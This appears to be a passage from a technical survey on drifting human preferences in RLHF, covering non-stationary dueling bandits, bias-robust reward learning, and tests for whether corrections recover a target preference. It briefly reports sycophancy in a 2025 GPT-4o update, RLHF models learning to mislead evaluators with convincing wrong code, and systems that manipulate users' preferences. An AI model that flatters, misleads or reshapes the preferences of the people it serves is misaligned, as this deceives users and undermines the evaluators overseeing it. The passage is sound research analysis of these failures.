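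Another of their algorithms, Monitored Dueling Bandits, adds a test for changes in preferences to any method designed for fixed preferences. In some rounds it compares the options that method picks, and in the rest it cycles through every pair of options. For each pair, it keeps a window of recent results and counts one option's wins in the older and newer halves. If the counts differ by more than a threshold, it discards what it has learned and restarts.

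With the recommended settings, monitoring takes 58% of all rounds if every switch changes some pair's preference by at least 60 percentage points. The ten options form 45 pairs. For changes of that size, each window holds 332 judgments, and the alarm goes off when the window's two halves differ by 50 wins or more. The theory also requires each stretch to last at least 51,000 rounds, five times as long as in the example. For changes of 10 points, the formula would require more than three times the available rounds for monitoring.

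DETECT, a version for weak regret, needs only 9 windows instead of 45. It first runs an ordinary method to find a likely winner, then compares that option with each of the others in turn. If the likely winner is the best option, these comparisons add no weak regret. However, DETECT can miss changes that don't involve the likely winner.

In simulations with 500 random sets of preferences, Monitored Dueling Bandits had lower regret than DEX3.S. But the preferences changed abruptly, with at least one of the winner's probabilities moving by 60 percentage points at each switch, and Kolpaczki and colleagues leave gradual drift to future work. They prove that weak regret has a worst-case lower bound of order √(SKT), as ordinary regret does. The regret bound for Beat the Winner Reset grows more slowly with T, but it depends on the size of the smallest gap, which can be tiny in the worst case.

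### Adapting to an unknown amount of change

Kleine Buening and Saha's ANACONDA was the first algorithm with a near-optimal guarantee that did not require knowing the amount of change. It compares randomly chosen pairs from a list of good options and removes an option when another has clearly beaten it over some period. Because a removed option could later become the best, the algorithm brings all options back for trial periods that start at random times. When no good options are left, it starts again. Its bound is K√(ST), where S need only count changes in the best option.

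Suk and Agarwal improved this to √(SKT) and made S smaller still by counting only significant shifts, which excludes brief or minor changes. A significant shift happens when every option has built up a regret of at least √(K × length of the period) over some period since the last such shift. With ten options and a period of 10,000 rounds, an option reaches that threshold if it trails the best option by about 3 percentage points on average.

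This result requires preferences to follow a consistent order in each round. If A beats B and B beats C, A's lead over C must be at least as large as either of the other leads and no larger than their sum. Bradley-Terry models satisfy both conditions. But even if each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model, the pooled choices of a panel may not.

Suk and Agarwal prove that no algorithm can match the result without these conditions. In their counterexample, a coin toss in each round decides between two exactly opposite sets of preferences. Option 2 is always close to the best, while options 1 and 3 swap between first and last place. All comparisons are 50:50 on average, so an algorithm cannot use them to identify the safe option. There are no significant shifts, yet every algorithm has a regret of at least T/8 in some version of this problem.

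Their later paper applies the same idea to Borda scores. The algorithm that Suk and Agarwal (2024) present in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, Meta-BOSSE, works as follows:

1. Pick both options mostly from a list of candidates, but sometimes from all K options.
2. Estimate each option's Borda score, correcting for how often the algorithm picks each pair.
3. Remove a candidate when another has had a clearly higher score over some period.
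4. Start fresh runs at random times and for various lengths, with all options back on the list.
5. Restart completely when no candidates remain.

The random picks become rarer as a run goes on. Earlier methods needed to know how much preferences change to set the rate of random picks, but this method sets the rate for each run based on the time since that run began. The random picks can't stop completely, because an option's Borda score depends on how it does against all opponents, including poor ones.

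That makes Borda regret harder to reduce. With fixed preferences, its lowest achievable order is K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), or about 1,000 for one stretch of 10,000 rounds, compared with 316 for Condorcet regret. Over ten stretches it comes to 10,000, and Meta-BOSSE matches this order without knowing how many stretches there are. The lower bound again describes a worst case, in which every stretch poses a hard new problem.

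For the ten-option example, the dynamic bounds compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Best option | Order of the bound | Value | Needs to know S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX3.S (Saha and Gupta) | Condorcet | √(SKT) | 3,200 | Yes |
| DEX3.S, not tuned to S | Condorcet | S√(KT) | 10,000 | No |
| ANACONDA (Kleine Buening and Saha) | Condorcet | K√(ST) | 10,000 | No |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2023 | Condorcet, with consistent order | √(SKT) | 3,200 | No |
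| Meta-BOSSE (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) | Borda | (SK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | 10,000 | No |

The bounds for untuned DEX3.S and ANACONDA are equal only because K and S are both 10. With 40 stretches, the bound would be 40,000 for DEX3.S and 20,000 for ANACONDA. The Borda figure measures a different kind of regret, so it does not mean that Meta-BOSSE makes worse choices than DEX3.S.

### Versions closer to language models

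A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of outputs, so a fixed list of options poorly describes what raters judge. Linear versions of the problem instead describe each output by features, such as its length. Algorithms for these versions learn a weight for each feature, which lets them predict preferences between outputs that nobody has compared.

Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, studies such a model, with choice probabilities that can follow the logistic function. The true weights never change, but judgments may arrive late and an adversary may reverse up to C of them. The algorithm gives less weight to judgments that seem unreliable. With d features, and leaving out logarithms, its regret is at most of order

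d × (√T + C + delay term).

This treats a change in raters' judgments as corruption, whereas dynamic regret treats it as a new preference to follow. But the protection is limited. If bias reverses 5% of 100,000 judgments, C is 5,000, while √T is 316. For a simpler version of the problem, Oh also proves a lower bound that includes the term d × C, so no algorithm can avoid that term in the worst case.

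*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for several sources of feedback. In each round, M sources compare the current policy's output with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's choice probabilities may differ from an ideal standard, as long as the differences add up to no more than ω over T rounds. These differences can depend on earlier rounds, so they could include drift. The best achievable regret is of order √(T/M) + ω.

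With 100,000 rounds and ten sources, √(T/M) is 100. Adding sources therefore helps only while ω is below about 100, or an average deviation of less than 0.1 percentage points per judgment. If the deviation averages 5 points, ω is 5,000, and hiring more raters with the same bias makes almost no difference. Treating all the labels as unbiased can be much worse, with regret of order ω√T in some cases, up to a maximum of order T.

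*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) lets the feature weights themselves drift, as raters' weight on length does in the running example. Its analysis treats the weights as fixed but slightly wrong within each short period. However, it uses numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and if those rewards were scores from human raters, changes in severity would no longer cancel.

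Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, do use comparisons, but to tune continuous settings, such as the weights in a mixture of rewards. In each round, their method

1. shifts the current settings slightly in a random direction, and by the same amount in the opposite direction
2. asks which of the two versions is better
3. uses the answer to estimate which way to move the settings.

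Its dynamic regret is at most of order T^(3/4) × √(1 + L/D), where L is the total distance that the best settings move and D is the width of the allowed range. The method doesn't need L as an input. If the best settings crossed the whole range three times, the bound would be twice as large as for settings that never moved.

The method assumes that the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, in the settings. That may be reasonable for a few settings but not for all the parameters of a language model. The method also assumes that small differences in loss affect raters' choices in a known, fixed way. Raters who become less consistent as they tire would violate that assumption.

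### When low regret means following a bias

Suppose an algorithm chooses between a concise answering style and one that is one unit longer. The concise style is better by 0.20 in log-odds, so raters with no preference for length choose it 55% of the time. As in the running example, their weight on length then rises from 0 to 0.40 over 20 weeks. Raters choose the two styles equally often in week 10, and by week 20 they choose the longer one 55% of the time.

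An algorithm with low dynamic regret switches to the longer style soon after week 10. By the stable standard, which gives length no weight, the longer style is the wrong choice for the rest of the run, and an algorithm that adapts faster makes this mistake sooner.

Using static regret does not remove the bias, because the biased judgments still determine which fixed option is the benchmark. From week 0 to week 20, the two styles come out equal overall because the raters' early preference for the concise style cancels out their later preference for the longer one. If the weight on length then stayed at 0.40 for a few more weeks, the longer style would become the best fixed option.

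Dynamic regret measures choices against the latest preference, while static regret measures them against something like a time average. The models of Oh and of Shi and colleagues have a stable target, but their guarantees weaken as the total bias grows. If a lasting bias affects a fixed share of judgments, the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so collecting more of the same data doesn't bring average regret down to zero.

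### Why reward-model training is a poor fit

Regret is most suitable as an objective when users see the options during learning, because poor options then harm them. Paid raters who judge outputs for a reward model can look at bad outputs without much harm, and those judgments may be informative. An algorithm that minimises ordinary regret would eventually compare the best option with itself, which provides no information for training a reward model. It would also avoid old, weak outputs, even though these can be useful anchor items for measuring drift.

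A long list of options is another obstacle. If every comparison used two new outputs, K would be larger than T, and √(KT) would exceed the highest possible regret. Bandits are better suited to choosing among a few model versions or system prompts. Even then, algorithms for fixed lists learn which options people prefer but do not produce a reward model that can score new outputs.

Collecting labels in batches causes further difficulty because these algorithms need each answer before choosing the next pair. The 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2* would have allowed only 13 updates between batches. Saha and Gupta leave delayed feedback to future work. Oh's bound includes a delay term, which is the square root of the total waiting time when delays need not be random. If 100,000 judgments arrive in batches of 5,000, each judgment waits about 2,500 rounds on average, and the total wait is about 250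 million rounds. The delay term is then about 16,000, or 50 times √T.

The algorithms for fixed lists also do not account for who made each judgment. If only the mix of raters changes, Monitored Dueling Bandits might restart and discard valid judgments. A linear version could use rater codes to give each rater a separate weight on length, but every extra weight weakens the guarantee. Adding 100 raters to a model with 10 features would raise d from 10 to 110, and the d√T part of Oh's bound from about 3,200 to 35,000.

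## Testing whether a correction recovered the target preference

A correction can recover one target preference and miss another, so a team has to choose its target before it can test the correction. It then needs evidence other than the drifting judgments, because a model that has learned the raters' bias will predict their judgments well.

### Arguments for each target

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's judgment, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or lapses of attention. Choices alone do not show why someone's judgment changed, so they recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

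The case for the latest standard is that people often know more by the end. Raters learn to spot errors, developers fix unclear guidelines, and users come to want different things. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI noted that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Judgments from before that change would be little help in learning how to give such advice.

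Later judgments can also take results into account. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated their chatbot conversations, then rated some of them again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Across 71 second ratings, trust changed most clearly (p = 0.045), mostly downwards. Participants said they had checked other sources or gone back over their options, which changed their ratings. The study therefore supports relying on better-informed judgments more than it supports relying on later ones. Paid raters who judge thousands of answers without acting on any of them don't gain this knowledge.

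Using raters' earlier standard as the target makes sense if the policy has affected how people judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training raised people's approval of a model's programming answers by 14.3% but barely made the answers more correct. Evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% because wrong programs had become more convincing. The evaluators' standards may not have changed at all, but judgments of outputs from before the training were more reliable.

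*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which the standards do change. Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want them if the system turned him into a believer. Converting him is a success by his latest standard. Using his first standard instead risks what the paper calls reward lock-in. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would act to keep him one. Retraining might not help, since he would ask for the same thing again.

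An average over time works best when changes are arbitrary and go in both directions. If raters favour long answers on some days and short ones on others, there is no reason to trust one day's ratings more than another's. But an average keeps part of any lasting bias, and it can reward a policy for influencing people. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob values the first conspiracy recommendation at −100 and each later one at +100. His ratings sum to 0 after two recommendations and +100 after three, so a system that maximises the sum over three or more recommendations gains by changing his preferences.

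An independently adjudicated reference provides a standard that doesn't depend on the drifting judgments. Exam scorers use benchmark responses this way. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes retraining or dismissing raters who disagree too often with the experts, or rescoring their work. Carroll and colleagues call a single standard chosen this way a privileged reward, and point out that someone has to justify the choice. Son and colleagues use the same term for their target, present preferences.

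Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for a system that can influence people and found none satisfactory. Each either rewarded undesirable influence in some situations or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable behaviour. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue more fundamentally that there may be no fixed preference to recover. People's expressed preferences depend on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price the options, so the method of asking partly creates the preference. This applies to an expert panel too. A team can still adopt the panel's verdicts as its target, but as a standard it has chosen rather than one it has discovered.

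A team can usually say in advance what should count for a feature like length, so the adjudicated reference is the best choice for the target preference. For matters of taste that no rule covers, the raters' latest standard is easier to defend, provided that they can explain why they changed it.

### Why accuracy on the newest batch can mislead

A time-split test trains the reward model on earlier batches and checks its predictions on the newest one. This measures how closely the model follows the raters' current behaviour. It is a good test if the target is the latest standard, but if the target is a stable standard, the test can give a higher score to a model that has learned the bias.

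In the running example of length bias, the outputs in each pair are nearly equal in quality, and by week 20 raters give length a weight of 0.40. A reward model that always prefers the longer output predicts about 58% of their choices. A model that has recovered the stable weight of 0 can only guess, so it predicts 50%. The time-split test therefore ranks the biased model first. Holding out random comparisons from every batch doesn't solve this, because the same raters still produce the test labels.

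An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The user test could not expose the problem because it measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal.

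A better test uses pairs that an independent panel has judged, including some in which the longer output is worse. Another test pairs an answer with a copy in which only one feature has been changed, for example by adding padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used such pairs to test four reward models trained on the same public dataset. It compared the models' preferences with those in a sample of 2,500 training examples and found that reward models often rely on superficial features more than the people who supplied the labels did. A correction can therefore estimate the raters' bias accurately and still leave the reward model more biased than the raters.

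### Judging old and new pairs with experienced and fresh raters

A crossed re-rating test separates changes in raters from changes in outputs. In the same week, experienced and new raters judge pairs from an early policy and pairs from the current one. The team assigns pairs to raters at random and hides which policy produced each pair. If the team also has the original judgments of the early pairs, it can check whether new raters judge them as the original raters did.

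The percentages in this table are invented. They show how often raters choose the longer of two outputs that differ by one unit of length.

| Raters (invented data) | Old pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original raters in week 0 | 50% | not available |
| Experienced raters in week 20 | 60% | 68% |
| Fresh raters in week 20 | 50% | 58% |

Without the crossed test, the team would see only a rise from 50% in week 0 to 68% in week 20. The old pairs have not changed, so the 10-point difference between experienced and fresh raters on them must come from the raters. New pairs add 8 points for both groups, which suggests that length is now correlated with something raters value, such as useful detail. In log-odds, the rise of 0.75 splits into about 0.40 from the raters and 0.35 from the outputs.

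The same pairs can test the correction. If the fresh raters' standard is the target, a corrected reward model should predict about 50% for the old pairs and 58% for the new ones. Predictions of 60% and 68% would mean the bias remains. Predictions of 50% for both would mean the correction had also removed the real change in the outputs. Only an independent panel can determine whether the new long answers deserve the extra 8 points, since fresh raters may also overvalue them.

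If the two groups agreed on old pairs but not on new ones, experienced raters might be reacting to something only the new policy does. Detecting a 10-point difference between the groups' gap on old pairs and their gap on new pairs takes about 750 independent judgments in each of the four week-20 cells, roughly twice the number needed per group to detect a simple 10-point difference between two groups.

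Comparing fresh raters with the original ones can be misleading if the original raters wrote the prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that if raters favour answers that agree with them, the bias should be strongest on prompts they wrote themselves. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 wrote their own prompts. In a project like that, the fresh raters would have less experience and would also not have written the prompts, so both groups should judge pairs of answers to prompts that other people wrote.

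How the team selects old pairs matters too. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied exams in which later raters rescore old responses. In one of their examples, a rescored response is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2, whatever its first score. If 90 responses in the sample first got a 2 and 10 first got a 1, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the later raters look stricter. If 20 first got a 2 and 80 first got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same raters look more lenient.

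The same thing can happen with comparisons. If raters choose the longer output 60% of the time in both periods, but the team rates again only the pairs in which the longer output first won, its win rate will appear to drop from 100% to 60%. Selecting pairs without regard to the first answer avoids this. For each first score, Donoghue and Sgammato instead compare the later scores with a second set of scores from the original period. In their simulations, this approach worked and the usual analysis did not.

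### Planting a known drift

Real judgments do not come with the true preference attached, but simulated ones can. A team can

1. choose a reward with known weights, such as 1 for quality and 0 for length
2. generate pairs of outputs, with or without changes in quality between policy versions
3. add a rater bias of known size and shape over time
4. draw raters' choices from the resulting probabilities
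5. fit each method to the same choices and compare the results with the original reward.

*ABC-Align* (2026) uses a version of this with a constant bias. The true reward has 20 random weights, to which a biased teacher adds a vector of length μ in a random direction. The true weight vector typically has length 4.5, so a μ of 1 reverses only about 7% of labels, while a μ of 4.5 reverses about a quarter. A team could simulate drift by letting μ grow from batch to batch. Reporting the share of reversed labels would make the size of the drift easier to compare between simulations.

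The test should include steady drift, a sudden jump, a rise followed by a recovery, and no drift. Other shapes can come from real records. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* bases its simulated experts on the accuracy of three people who labelled images. One person's accuracy changed abruptly, and the other two people's accuracy changed more gradually. The gradual cases are more realistic for diligent raters, since both of those people passed the attention checks. These accuracy curves are better for modeling changes in a rater's consistency than changes in their criteria.

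Testing a correction at only one drift rate can be misleading. *ANML* (2026) added outdated labels to a small wine-classification dataset that already contained 30% adversarial data. At a drift rate of 0.3, giving older examples less weight cut one method's error from 14.4% to 12.6%. At rates of 0.4 and above, the bad labels overwhelmed every method. The weighting also had no benefit on static benchmarks.

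The simulation should also include cases in which the outputs and the raters change together. Donoghue and Sgammato held the quality of responses fixed and changed only the scoring. That design can test whether a method detects rater drift, but not whether it mistakes better outputs for rater drift. The simulated choices should also sometimes follow a different formula from the one the methods fit, because a random-walk filter will do well if the simulated preferences follow a random walk.

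The first of three useful measures is the error in the weights after dividing them all by the weight on quality. The division matters because comparisons alone do not determine the scale of the rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also proves this for rewards with their own noise.

Pairwise accuracy should be measured against labels from the known reward, without bias or noise. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) trains on noisy preferences but tests against the clean underlying reward. Accuracy then measures how well the model recovers the target preference rather than how well it predicts raters' mistakes.

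The last measure is the quality of a policy trained on the fitted reward, again judged by the known one. A simple stand-in is to generate 16 outputs and keep the one with the highest fitted reward. If quality and length vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the expected results are:

| Weight on length left in the reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Average quality of the chosen output | Average length of the chosen output |
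|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 88% | 1.64 | 0.66 |

A leftover weight of 0.20 on length lowers quality by only 2% but makes the chosen outputs a third of a standard deviation longer. The test should therefore record the biased feature as well as the overall reward. Full training can optimise the reward much more strongly than choosing among 16 outputs does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that, in an idealised setting, training makes the policy more or less agreeable depending on whether raters' bias favours agreeable or truthful answers.

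### How much the unidentified bias could matter

Even a method that passes these simulations cannot determine the overall level of bias from ordinary comparisons. The team can use sensitivity analysis to see whether its decision changes under a range of assumptions about that level.

In the length example, raters' choices imply a total weight on length of 0 in week 0 and 0.40 in week 20. Each total is the stable weight plus that week's bias. In the earlier choice between a concise style and one that is a unit longer, the concise style scores 0.20 higher before length is counted, so the longer style should win only if the stable weight on length is above 0.20.

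| Assumed bias in week 0 | Implied stable weight | Implied bias in week 20 | Better style |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Longer |
| −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Concise |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Concise |
| +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.50 | Concise |

The decision changes only if the first raters undervalued length by more than 0.20. That would mean they chose the longer of two otherwise equal outputs 50% of the time when they should have chosen it more than 55% of the time. The team can judge whether a bias that large is plausible more easily than it can estimate the exact bias.

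Adjudicated pairs can narrow the range. On equally good pairs that differ by one unit of length, 400 rater choices estimate length bias to within about ±0.20, which may be too imprecise if the decision is close.

The assumed form of the bias also matters. In the earlier calculation with the formulas from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a shift from 50% to 53% multiplied the odds of the favoured response by 3.3. The same 3-point shift from 90% to 93% would multiply them by 49. A team should therefore try both a constant shift in percentage points and a constant shift in log-odds.

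### Signs that a correction has failed

If rater or batch terms jump whenever the developer releases a new policy version, they may be absorbing changes in the outputs. In the invented crossed test, the raters' own drift was about 0.40, so a fitted batch term of 0.75 in week 20 would also have absorbed the change in outputs. Raters can also adapt to a new policy, so a jump doesn't prove there is an error, but it is a reason to run the crossed test.

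A conclusion that depends on the choice of reference batch is another warning sign. The team can refit the model with different reference batches and check whether the same policy still ranks first. If it doesn't, the data alone don't show which policy is best, and the team needs an independent reason to trust one batch.

Checking each batch separately can also help. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* did this because its annotators labelled the second batch after the researchers had analysed the first, which could have influenced them. For one annotator, the first batch was enough to show three of the main results, but a link between annoyance and sentences with "we" as the subject appeared only in the second. A result that appears in only one batch may be due to chance, so the team should test the difference between batches directly.

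Finally, a correction may improve the reward model only on recent data. If the target is the latest standard, this can be the right result, even if the model gets worse on old batches. If the target is stable, the correction should also help on adjudicated pairs from early policies wherever the uncorrected model was biased. In that case, a model that improves only on the newest raters' choices has probably learned their bias more accurately.
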